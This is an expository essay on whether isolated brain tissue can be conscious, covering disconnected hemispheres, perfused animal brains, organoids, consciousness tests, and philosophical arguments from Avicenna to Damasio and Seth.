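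These numbers are hard to take seriously as measures of consciousness. The program had only two categories, so it could rate even a healthy teenager's working hemisphere no higher than "minimally conscious". The 65 percent is also barely above the 58 percent of training patients (26 of 45) who were minimally conscious. Blauwblomme and colleagues call the result only indicative, because the program was trained on adults with severe brain damage.

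Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a larger group. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy, with a median age of about 20, and 24 healthy people. They could analyse the isolated hemisphere in only eight patients because, in the other 18, the damage covered too much of the area where the default-mode network normally lies. The results therefore describe the best-preserved hemispheres rather than typical ones.

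The researchers chose a point in the precuneus, a region near the middle of the back of the brain, and looked for places whose activity rose and fell with it. In the isolated hemispheres, these still included the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, as they normally do in the default-mode network. Such positive connections didn't differ significantly from those in healthy people, but negative connections, in which one region's activity falls as the other's rises, were significantly weaker.

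Bauer and colleagues describe the positive connections as identical to those of the controls, but a comparison with eight patients could easily miss a moderate difference. Some signal may also have leaked across from the working hemisphere, because the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex lie close to the midline and the researchers had blurred the images slightly to reduce noise. Any leakage was probably small, since they found no significant correlation between the isolated hemisphere and the other side.

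The weaker negative connections could partly result from the analysis. Before looking for connections, the researchers subtracted the average signal of the whole brain, a common step that tends to create negative correlations. In these patients, the average combines two hemispheres that no longer communicate, so subtracting it may have a different effect than in a healthy brain.

Two of the patients had also been scanned before surgery, when each had a single default-mode network spanning both hemispheres. After surgery, each hemisphere had its own. In one patient, however, the link to the medial prefrontal cortex on the isolated side was no longer visible after five months.

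### Is the default-mode network necessary for consciousness?

Bauer and colleagues argue that the default-mode network is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. If they are right, the scans remove one reason to think the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, but give no reason to think it is conscious.

They point out that connections in this network are weaker in patients with more severe disorders of consciousness, and that researchers have seen them break down under propofol and ketamine. Colombo and colleagues cite other studies in which the network persisted in coma, general anaesthesia and deep non-REM sleep. Both sets of findings could be true, because connections can weaken without disappearing, and the result may depend on the drug and the dose.

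If the network can persist under anaesthesia, it isn't sufficient for consciousness, but it could still be necessary. To show that it isn't necessary, researchers would have to find experience without it. Studies of psychedelics come close to this, since the drugs disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

Ketamine is a harder case for Bauer and colleagues. They count it among the drugs that cause loss of consciousness, but people often report dreams after taking it, as in the comparison of anaesthetics described earlier. If the network breaks down at similar doses, it does so in people who are probably still having experiences. Neither example is decisive, because a disrupted network is still present, but the claim that consciousness requires this network is stronger than the evidence for it.

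The EEG and the scans need not conflict. The scans track fluctuations lasting ten seconds or more, which may largely follow the wiring within the hemisphere, and the surgeons left most of that wiring in place. Slow waves show what the cells are doing from moment to moment. A hemisphere could therefore keep the networks of a waking brain while its cells behave as they do in deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues cite experiments in rodents that link slow waves to unusually strong connections in the default-mode network, so intact networks might even be a result of the sleep-like state. The Milan and Bonn teams studied different patients, so recording EEG and brain scans in the same people would be a more direct test.

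The EEG is more useful than the scans for judging whether the hemisphere is conscious, because it distinguishes deep sleep from waking more reliably. Both teams recommend measuring the perturbational complexity index next. A varied, widespread response to a magnetic pulse on the isolated side would make the case for an island of awareness much stronger. However, surgeons disconnected the hemisphere because of its seizures, and the pulse could trigger another one.

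### Whole brains outside the body

A whole brain keeps its thalamus and at least part of its brainstem, so it is more likely than a lone hemisphere to stay awake. In the 1960s the American neurosurgeon Robert White and colleagues removed the brains of rhesus monkeys, kept them alive by pumping blood through them, and recorded electrical activity. This showed that a primate's brain can stay active without a body, but not that the monkeys were conscious, because a brain can be electrically active in deep sleep or coma. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, describe the activity in perfused monkey and dog brains as generally rudimentary and strongly suppressed.

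Smaller brains can survive in a dish. *Characterizing the Input-Output Function of the Olfactory-Limbic Pathway in the Guinea Pig* describes how researchers anaesthetise a guinea pig, chill its brain with cold salt solution, remove it, and pump an oxygenated solution through one of its arteries. They warm the brain slowly from 15 to 32 °C before recording. Bayne and colleagues report that in such brains, signals still travel through chains of several cells and connections can strengthen with use, as they do in learning. This is evidence that the circuits work, but it doesn't show that the brain is awake.

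In the best-known experiment of this kind, Vrselja and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had restored some functions of pig brains four hours after death, using a system called BrainEx. According to *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*, they connected the brain's arteries to a pump that imitated the heartbeat. For up to six hours, the pump circulated a fluid that had no blood cells but contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen, as well as substances that help prevent cell death.

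*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that blood vessels responded again, cells used energy, fewer cells died, and a small number of neurons that the researchers tested separately still had working connections. But the brain as a whole showed no EEG activity.

*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* concludes that this silence ruled out any recovery of consciousness. That is reasonable for those brains during those six hours. But the silence doesn't show that a brain in this condition can't become active, because the fluid contained agents that inhibit nerve cells, which Bayne and colleagues suggest may explain the flat recordings. Without them, the brains might have stayed silent anyway after four hours without oxygen, or they might have had seizures, slow waves or something closer to waking activity.

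A later experiment preserved much more brain activity. Shariff and colleagues separated the head's blood supply from the body's in two living, anaesthetised pigs, and kept blood flowing to the head with a computer-controlled pump that copied each pig's own pulse. Electrodes on and deep inside the brain recorded almost unchanged activity for five hours.

These brains were still inside the pigs' heads, and the researchers had separated only the circulation, not the nerves. The experiment shows that a machine can replace the heart without disturbing the brain's activity, but it didn't test a brain without sensory input.

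The anaesthetic makes the recordings hard to interpret. The pigs received ketamine and two other drugs during recording, and the researchers found the pigs' brain activity almost indistinguishable from that of awake people, apart from activity related to open eyes. The pigs may have had experiences, as people on ketamine often do, or this kind of recording may not distinguish waking from anaesthesia well enough. Either way, normal-looking activity in a perfused brain would not be enough to show that it was awake.

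A 2024 study, *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, came closer to a brain in a vat by pumping a warm, blood-based fluid through pig brains outside the body. The researchers also connected some of the brains to a pig's liver, and concluded that the liver helps protect the brain's neurons and electrical activity after the heart has stopped.

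As with White's monkeys, electrical activity alone would not show that these brains were awake. The liver's effect also shows that the body does more for the brain than supply it with sensations. A separated brain may fail because of poor blood chemistry rather than a lack of sensory input.

### Organoids

Unlike every other case here, organoids have never been part of a body. A disconnected hemisphere may have years of memories to draw on, as a dreamer does, but an organoid has no such history. If consciousness needs past contact with the world, organoids can't have it, however active they become.

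Researchers have found cell types from several brain regions in organoids, including neurons from deep and superficial layers of the cortex, according to slides from the National Academies. The cells fire, and some organoids produce complex waves that resemble the EEG of premature babies in some ways. But when Bayne and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, organoids still had no blood vessels of their own and no well-defined overall layout.

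The research has moved quickly since then, but Scientific American reports that most scientists still don't think organoids are close to being conscious. They base that judgement mainly on how simple organoids are, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in them. A test is hard to design because the organoid waves that resemble a baby's EEG could have quite different causes, and a conscious organoid might produce waves unlike any human's.

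### Testing for consciousness without reports

Researchers trust measures such as the perturbational complexity index because the scores usually agree with what people report. An island of awareness can't report anything, either at the time or later. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen argue that the measures may therefore fail in the cases where Bayne and colleagues want to use them.

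They compare the problem to taking a bird's temperature. A person at rest with a temperature of 40 °C is ill, but about 40 °C is normal for many birds, so a doctor who applied the human standard would conclude that a healthy bird was sick. Complexity scores could mislead in the same way. Slices of cortex in a dish score about 0.2 on a version of the index, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but nobody knows what 0.2 means for a slice. To find out, researchers would need an independent sign of when the slice is conscious.

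Cecconi and colleagues also object that a single number can't capture subjective experience. Complexity may be necessary for consciousness, but an unconscious network could be complex too. They think consciousness probably also needs features such as a first-person point of view and a sense of the present moment. This affects how we should treat such tissue, because a system that has experiences but no sense that they are its own might not be able to suffer.

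Bayne, Seth and Massimini replied in the same journal. They agree that consciousness has several dimensions, but point out that a sign of something need not define it. Crying is a sign of pain, but it isn't the same thing as pain. This answers the complaint about a single number, but it doesn't help with the bird, because we only know that crying goes with pain from people who can tell us what they feel.

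On that problem, they make three points:

- Anyone who thinks that animals are conscious already relies on signs that researchers first checked in humans.
- Isolated hemispheres, perfused brains and organoids consist of living neurons, so the step from a human brain is smaller than the step to a computer.
- Complexity is more than a correlate of consciousness, because it could explain why experience is both unified and rich in detail.

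They also accept that scores from slices can't be compared directly with those from whole brains, because researchers use different techniques and measure at different scales.

The comparison with animals is fair, but a dog that limps and whimpers provides evidence from its behaviour as well as its brain, while an organoid provides only evidence from neural tissue. The argument from explanation depends on a theory that other researchers dispute. If complexity explains why experience is unified and rich, a high score is some evidence of experience even in unfamiliar tissue, but if complexity merely accompanies experience in humans, the bird problem remains.

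The objection to judging isolated brain tissue by human standards is much stronger for organoids than for a hemisphere disconnected by hemispherotomy. The hemisphere is part of a human brain that developed in a body, and researchers can compare it with the other half of the same brain. A perfused pig brain falls somewhere in between, since researchers can compare it with the brains of living pigs.

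One way to extend the tests is to use many at once. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues propose starting with every test that seems at least somewhat reasonable, seeing which ones tend to agree, refining the set and repeating the process. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch recommend starting this process with animals.

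Bayne and colleagues (2020) suggest disconnecting a hemisphere in animals while leaving its visual input intact in some of them. If slow waves still dominated the hemisphere despite signals from the eyes, that would be good evidence that it lacks arousal more than sensation. If visual input was enough to restore a waking pattern, the old idea that the senses keep the brain awake would be worth reconsidering, at least for a cortex that has lost its usual arousal system.

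## Could a whole brain without a body sustain awareness?

Nobody has kept a brain awake outside its body, so the answer depends partly on argument. Philosophers have discussed a similar case for a thousand years. More recent arguments start from evidence on floatation, sleep, illness and surgery, but none of those cases removes everything a body provides while leaving the brain able to stay awake.

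### Avicenna's floating man

Avicenna (Ibn Sīnā), a Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, asked readers to imagine coming into existence all at once, fully formed, and hovering in the air or a void. They see nothing, they can't feel the air, and their limbs don't touch one another. He thought a man in this situation would have no doubt that he existed, but would not affirm that he had limbs, a heart or a brain. Most scholars call him the flying man, but Alwishah, in *Ibn Sīnā on Floating Man Arguments*, considers "floating" the more accurate translation.

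The argument has four steps:

1. The floating man affirms that he exists.
2. He does not affirm that he has a body.
3. What he affirms is distinct from what he does not affirm.
4. His soul is therefore distinct from his body.

The usual objection is to step 3. Adamson (2025) explains it in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt* using the example of Spiderman. Someone can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spiderman, even though they are the same person. Similarly, the floating man could be aware of himself without realising that this awareness is the activity of a brain.

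Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, defend Avicenna by reading the floating man argument as a narrower claim about the soul's essence. Avicenna believed that anyone who grasps what a thing is, and then considers one of its essential features, can't deny that it has that feature. For example, someone who grasps what a triangle is can't deny that it has three sides, but needn't suppose that the sides are equal, so equal sides aren't essential to triangles. If the floating man can grasp his own soul without any idea of a body, a connection to a body isn't part of the soul's essence.

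This answers the Spiderman objection for anyone who accepts Avicenna's theory of knowledge, but the conclusion is then too narrow to show that awareness could exist without a body. Adamson and Benevich point out that a thing can necessarily have a feature that is not part of its essence. Pythagoras' theorem is true of every right-angled triangle, yet people can understand what a right-angled triangle is without knowing the theorem. Awareness could depend on a living body in the same way.

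Avicenna also doesn't argue for step 1 in this passage, because he expects a perceptive reader to see that it is true. But readers who try to imagine the case can draw on years of sensory experience, whereas the floating man has never had any.

The floating man still has a body. His heart, though he doesn't notice it, presumably pumps blood to his brain, so he is more like someone in a floatation tank than a brain in a vat. Josipovic and Miskovic mention a similar real experience: some people report having felt present during dreamless sleep, without images and sometimes without a sense of having a body. These reports suggest that people can be aware without feeling that they have a body, but they don't show that people can be aware without having one, because all the sleepers had living bodies.

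Imagining awareness in a bodiless brain also doesn't show that such a brain could support it. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that we learn little about the actual world by imagining situations that the laws of nature probably rule out. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, add that it is unclear what we should imagine. A bodiless brain could mean neurons alone, or neurons with their supporting cells and the immune cells that influence mood and pain. Until we know which of these are needed for experience, imagining a brain in a jar tells us very little about whether it could be aware.

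### From less input to none

The modern argument starts from evidence that people in floatation tanks stay aware despite losing most of what they normally see, hear and feel. People with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome lose much more, and some later recall vivid experiences. If experience survives each reduction in input, perhaps it would also survive the loss of the rest.

Evidence that a patient can be conscious with very little input does not show that a brain could be conscious with none, because experience might need a small amount. Suppose we could measure input on a single scale, and a patient with 5 percent of the normal amount was conscious. That would rule out any theory on which consciousness needs more than 5 percent, but not a theory on which it needs 1 percent.

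The extreme cases are still useful, because each one limits how much input such a minimum could require. But they remove different kinds of input. The table compares them with an isolated hemisphere and with a brain that researchers have removed from the body and supplied with fluid.

| Case | Outside sensing | Bodily sensing | Brainstem arousal | Blood supply | Evidence for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
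| Floatation tank | Strongly reduced | Less from skin and muscles; heartbeat and breathing intact | Intact | Normal | Strong: people describe it |
| Ganzfeld | Strong, but without structure | Largely intact | Intact | Normal | Strong: people describe it, often as it happens |
| Dreaming | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Active, but with different brain chemistry from waking | Normal | Strong: people describe it on waking |
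| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | Greatly reduced; some patients hear | Greatly reduced from skin and muscles; unclear for internal organs | Usually intact | Normal | Fairly strong: brain responses to instructions, and some later memories |
| Isolated hemisphere | None, except smell in some patients | None known | Cut off | Normal, shared with the other hemisphere | Weak: EEG resembles deep sleep |
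| Perfused brain outside the body | None | None through nerves; some through chemicals in the fluid | Brainstem at least partly present, but not known to keep the brain awake | Artificial | None so far: some electrical activity, but no sign of waking |

In the four cases with good evidence for experience, the arousal system works and a living body supplies the blood. In the two cases where nerves no longer carry signals from the body, the arousal system is either cut off or not known to work. So if an isolated hemisphere has no experience, we can't tell whether it needed signals from the body or only arousal.

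To test the modern argument, researchers would need a brain with working arousal, a good blood supply and no sensory signals. Ketamine comes closest because it can block signals from both inside and outside the body, but the patient's body still supports the brain.

### Cause or component?

Suppose a perfused brain stayed in a sleep-like state and woke only when researchers sent it artificial signals like those from a heart and lungs. We would know that the brain needed those signals to wake, but not what role they played.

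Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles the body might play in experience. It might only be a cause that puts the brain into the right state, in which case anything else that did so would work as well. Lightning is this kind of cause of a forest fire, because a burning cigarette can also start one. Or the body might be a component, so that what happens in it is part of what experience is, just as oxygen is part of a fire because burning is partly a reaction with oxygen. Philosophers call this second role constitutive.

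Bayne and colleagues apply the distinction to the structures below the cortex. If these are only causes, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them and make an isolated hemisphere conscious. If they are components, no stimulation of the cortex alone would be enough, but a whole brain outside the body could still be conscious because it keeps those structures. Some may be causes and others components. For example, the brainstem might only make the cortex excitable, while parts of the thalamus might help make up experience by connecting distant areas of the cortex.

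A plank is part of a boat even though a carpenter can replace it. Similarly, the body could be replaceable and still be a component of consciousness, not only a cause of it. A better test is whether the replacement must respond to the brain. If a recording of old heartbeat signals kept a brain conscious as well as a real heart did, the heart would probably be only a cause. If the brain stayed conscious only when it could control the substitute heart, the body would more plausibly be a component. Even that would not be conclusive, because a cause may also have to respond to what it affects.

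Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, doubt that anyone can yet tell whether the body is a component of awareness or only a cause of it. Any change in brain activity alters blood flow, hormones and other bodily processes, which in turn alter the brain, so researchers can't simply hold the brain or the body constant while varying the other. This is a good reason not to assume that the body is only a cause, but it isn't evidence that the body is a component.

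### Would a working vat be a body?

Philosophers usually imagine a brain in a vat of nutrients, connected to a computer that sends it the signals it would normally receive. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what such a vat would have to do.

A vat would have to keep the brain alive. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but accounts for about 20 percent of its oxygen-based energy use. When an area becomes more active, its blood flow rises, so the vat would need to adjust the supply to each area from moment to moment.

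The brain would also need some control over the vat. In a living body, the brain can raise blood sugar by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenaline from the adrenal glands. The cortisol then acts on the brain and helps to regulate its own release. Similar loops control salts and water. If the vat took part in all of these loops, it and the brain would regulate each other.

To give the brain ordinary experiences, the vat would also need to supply realistic sensations. For sight, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the right pattern and update the pattern each time the brain sent a command to move the eyes. Cosmelli and Thompson think no computer could do this just by stimulating nerve endings, and that the brain would need real sense organs and a means of moving them. They conclude that any working vat would be a substitute body, through which the brain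 could sense its surroundings and act on them.

Realistic sensations matter less here because they are needed to reproduce normal perception. A brain could be aware without perceiving anything realistic, such as a convincing street.

The demands of keeping a brain alive are harder to dismiss, and the animal evidence is mixed. A pump replaced the heart in Shariff and colleagues' pigs, but the experiment with a pig's liver suggests that a pump may not be enough. However, even a sophisticated life-support system need not count as a body. A dialysis machine does the work of a kidney, but several of them side by side would not obviously be an organism.

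Thompson and Cosmelli also compare the brain to a stomach. In their view, experience is something a whole organism does, so a brain without a body doesn't have experiences, just as a stomach without a body doesn't digest. But the reason a stomach on a laboratory bench doesn't digest is that it has no food in it, and digestion by definition requires food. The comparison assumes that experience depends on the body in the same way, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

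They also concede two points that leave room for a conscious brain in a vat. They leave open whether a brain could have some kind of consciousness if its bodily signals only roughly matched normal ones. They also accept that experience might depend entirely on the state of the brain, even if no brain could get into that state without a body. Their argument is therefore stronger as advice about how to explain consciousness than as proof that a brain without a body would have none.

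### Damasio on feelings and the body

Damasio and Damasio (2024) argue in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* that consciousness begins with feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and the sense of breathing, through which an organism experiences how well its life is going. In their view, the nervous system and the body's interior produce these feelings together.

In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) propose that feelings arise because the body and nervous system mix in certain places. One is the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. Around 80 percent of its fibres have no myelin, the fatty insulation that lets other nerves carry fast, precise signals. Nearby chemicals can influence these bare fibres along their length, so they can carry slow, continuous signals that reflect the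 state of the surrounding tissue. The body and nervous system can also mix in parts of the brain that lack the barrier that normally keeps many substances in the blood away from brain tissue.

These details explain how the body could steadily influence the brain, but not why the mixing should feel like anything. The same pathways help control blood pressure, which changes throughout the day without most people noticing.

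If the proposal is right, a perfused brain is also less cut off than it appears. One of the unprotected areas senses salt in the blood, and another detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. The fluid pumped into the brain would carry chemical signals to both. If it were too salty, the brain might conceivably feel thirsty.

Thompson and Cosmelli quote a passage from Damasio's earlier book, *Descartes' Error*, in which he suspected that a brain in a vat would have "some mind", though probably not a normal one, if it received realistic imitations of the body's signals. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He argued that if the signals are exactly the same as those in a living body, the mind should be normal, and if they can't be the same, the thought experiment is impossible.

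Thompson and Cosmelli reply that identical signals would not keep two brains in identical states, because tiny differences between the brains would grow. Most bodily signals also depend on what the brain did a moment earlier, so the signals would soon differ too. This explains why a brain in a vat might drift away from normal experience, but not why its experience would stop.

In his later work, Damasio seems to hold that feelings require real organs. A review of his book *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* quotes him as saying that feelings involve exchanges with "the actual viscera in our interior". If feelings strictly require these exchanges, even perfect artificial signals would not produce them, and his earlier suspicion was wrong.

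Other researchers agree that feeling comes first but think it is based in the brain. According to *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the brainstem processes that keep people awake are themselves a kind of feeling and make up the subject who has experiences. A whole brain outside the body could keep those processes if its brainstem survived, but an isolated hemisphere has lost them.

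### Seth on prediction and staying alive

Anil Seth also ties experience to the regulation of the body, but through prediction. In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) argue that the sense of being an embodied self depends on the brain's predictions about the body's internal state, which serve mainly to control that state. For example, blood pressure briefly rises when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. On this account, emotions and moods are what such predictions feel like, which is why they seem good or bad instead of having a shape or a location. Seth writes in *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus) that our experiences happen "with, through, and because of our living bodies".

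Seth suggests that the most basic experience may be a shapeless feeling of being alive. If so, the pure awareness that meditators report might still contain this feeling after everything else has faded.

It is not clear what this view implies for a brain without a body. If experience consists of predictions, a brain might go on predicting a heartbeat after losing its heart, much as amputees feel a missing limb. But the predictions would no longer control anything, and no signals would correct them.

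Seth also emphasises that each neuron constantly works to keep itself alive. If living cells are enough for experience, a perfused brain has them, and losing the rest of the body need not end experience. If experience requires a whole organism that regulates itself, losing the body probably would end it. The paper that introduced islands of awareness, which Seth co-wrote, leaves open whether a brain outside the body could be conscious.

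### Theories that need only a brain

Most theories of consciousness place its physical basis entirely in the brain. Bayne and colleagues point out that all of these theories allow for islands of awareness, but under different conditions.

Integrated information theory equates the quantity of consciousness with Φ, so a brain outside the body would be as conscious as its Φ was high. Signals from the body could help keep the brain in a state with high Φ, but they would not be part of the experience.

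According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. This happens through ignition, a sudden spread of activity across regions of the frontal and parietal lobes, or their equivalents. A memory or an imagined scene could presumably set off ignition in a brain with no working senses, if the brain were awake enough.

The two theories could have different implications for a healthy perfused brain with very little activity. Under integrated information theory, an almost inactive cortex could still have experiences, but under global workspace theory it would have none without ignition. Recording the brain's activity would not show which theory was right, because the brain could not report whether it was experiencing anything.

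The philosopher Ned Block defends the general idea behind such theories. He accepts that the body affects experience, but only through its effects on the brain. Block thinks the experience would occur even in a brain that had come together by chance, if it had the right pattern of activity. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that neurons without blood vessels and supporting cells would not hold together long enough to experience anything. That is a good objection to the idea that neurons alone could have experiences, but it doesn't apply to a whole brain with its blood vessels and a suitable pump.

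Singer and Damasio accept that such theories help explain rich and complex experience, but they argue that even a highly integrated system must be anchored by bodily feelings to be conscious at all. The disagreement is partly about whether experience could occur without any feeling of the body. People who have lost much of their bodily sensation provide some evidence on this question.

### People with little bodily sensation

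Thompson and Cosmelli quote an argument for the brain-based view from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. The brain represents every part of the body that we can feel, and damage to the relevant brain area removes the feeling, but losing the body part often doesn't remove it, as phantom limb pain shows. The brain therefore seems to matter more than the limb, even for experiences of the body.

Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such cases concern particular experiences in people who are already conscious. A phantom hand shows that someone can feel a hand without having one, but it doesn't explain why that person is conscious at all. They think the body's role is to maintain this background consciousness, and an amputee still has nearly all of their body.

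This reply is fair, but it is less convincing for people who have lost much more sensation. A complete spinal cord injury in the neck can remove feeling and movement from most of the body, yet the person remains plainly conscious. If consciousness depended on the total amount of bodily sensation, such an injury should noticeably reduce it.

Damasio's supporters can point to the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. According to Singer and Damasio, the spinal cord mainly carries signals about pain, temperature and tissue damage, while the vagus carries signals from organs that are functioning normally. A person with a broken neck could therefore keep much of the input that Damasio considers most important.

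Patients who have also lost signals from the head and internal organs would be a better test. Even Rohaut's patient, who had no sight, hearing or touch, may still have received signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Some people with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome may have lost more of these signals, but the evidence for their experiences doesn't include a measure of how many remained.

Ketamine is probably the best evidence for the view that a brain could sustain awareness without a body. Those who think the body is necessary can reply that ketamine blocks only the usual effects of the body's signals. The brainstem still helps to control the heart, and the blood still carries oxygen, sugar and hormones. If the body is a component of experience because of this two-way regulation, and not because people feel it, ketamine leaves the body's contribution intact.

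That reply protects the theory but also changes it, because if unfelt regulation is enough, experience doesn't depend on bodily feelings such as hunger or a heartbeat. Supporters would then have to explain which kinds of regulation matter and why a machine that provided them would not be enough.

Timing is another point of disagreement. The philosopher Andy Clark suggests that conscious experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together to within a few thousandths of a second. Signals that travel through the body and the surroundings are too slow for that, so he thinks they may influence experience without being part of it. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that what a person sees or hears may change quickly, but the background state of being awake changes slowly, and the body could help sustain that state. Both could be right if fast activity in the brain determines what people experience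 and slower processes determine whether they experience anything.

### Losing a body and never having one

A brain that loses its body in adulthood developed with one. Its cortex contains maps of the skin and muscles, its visual areas have processed millions of scenes, and it has memories. If it stayed awake, it might have dreams, thoughts or the sense of a whole phantom body.

A brain that had never had a body would lack most of this, and its circuits would probably develop differently. Cosmelli and Thompson describe research in which feedback from muscle twitches during sleep helped adjust spinal reflex circuits and organise the area of the cortex that handles touch. In other experiments, infant ferrets heard sounds as if through adult ears. The results suggested that changes in how the auditory cortex represents sound location come from the growth of the ears, not from changes in the brain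 alone. Hormones from the rest of the body also influence how neurons connect.

Bayne and colleagues ask whether a conscious system needs a history of interaction with the world, or whether rich activity could develop without that history, as it would have to in an organoid. Evidence from adults can't answer this, because even adults who have lost a sense have years of past input to draw on.

However, a brain could need a history with a body only because that history shapes its wiring. If so, a brain with the same wiring should have the same capacities however it formed. Cosmelli and Thompson accept that a structure's past may not affect whether it is conscious now, although it may affect what its states are about.

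Avicenna's floating man combines the two cases, because he is newly created but fully formed and so has an adult's mind without a past. Readers who find it obvious that he would know he existed may be imagining an adult who has just lost his senses. It is much less obvious that a mind with no past sensations would have a concept of existing.

### Minutes, days and months

Bayne and colleagues point out that a brain revived without its body could have experiences for a short time even if it needed external input to sustain them. Such brief experiences would show that experience can occur without current interaction with the world, but not that a bodiless brain could have anything like a normal mental life.

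The effects of losing input also develop at different speeds. People in a Ganzfeld start to see images within minutes, but neurons that receive too little input take hours or days to become more excitable. In the cats with a cut through the midbrain, waking-type EEG took more than a week to return. A bodiless brain might therefore be silent on the first day and wake later, or be awake at first and gradually hallucinate more and more.

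Even if a brain without a body stayed awake, its experience might become disordered. People in the dark for days can have trouble telling whether they are awake, and the normal sleep-wake cycle breaks down in severe Guillain-Barré syndrome. A bodiless brain would have no daylight, meals or conversation to mark the time, and no sensations to correct a false belief about where it was. It might have fragments of dreams and never recognize them as dreams.

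Researchers could learn more by keeping a whole animal brain at body temperature, without drugs that suppress its neurons, in a fluid that matched normal blood as closely as possible. They could then measure the complexity of its activity over several days, with and without artificial signals from a heart and lungs. If, without those signals, the activity became as complex as a waking brain's, that would be strong evidence that arousal and blood chemistry matter more than bodily sensation. If it did so only with the signals, the result would support Damasio and Seth, though the signals might cause awareness without being part of it. If the experiment worked, it might create an animal that could suffer but had no way to show it.
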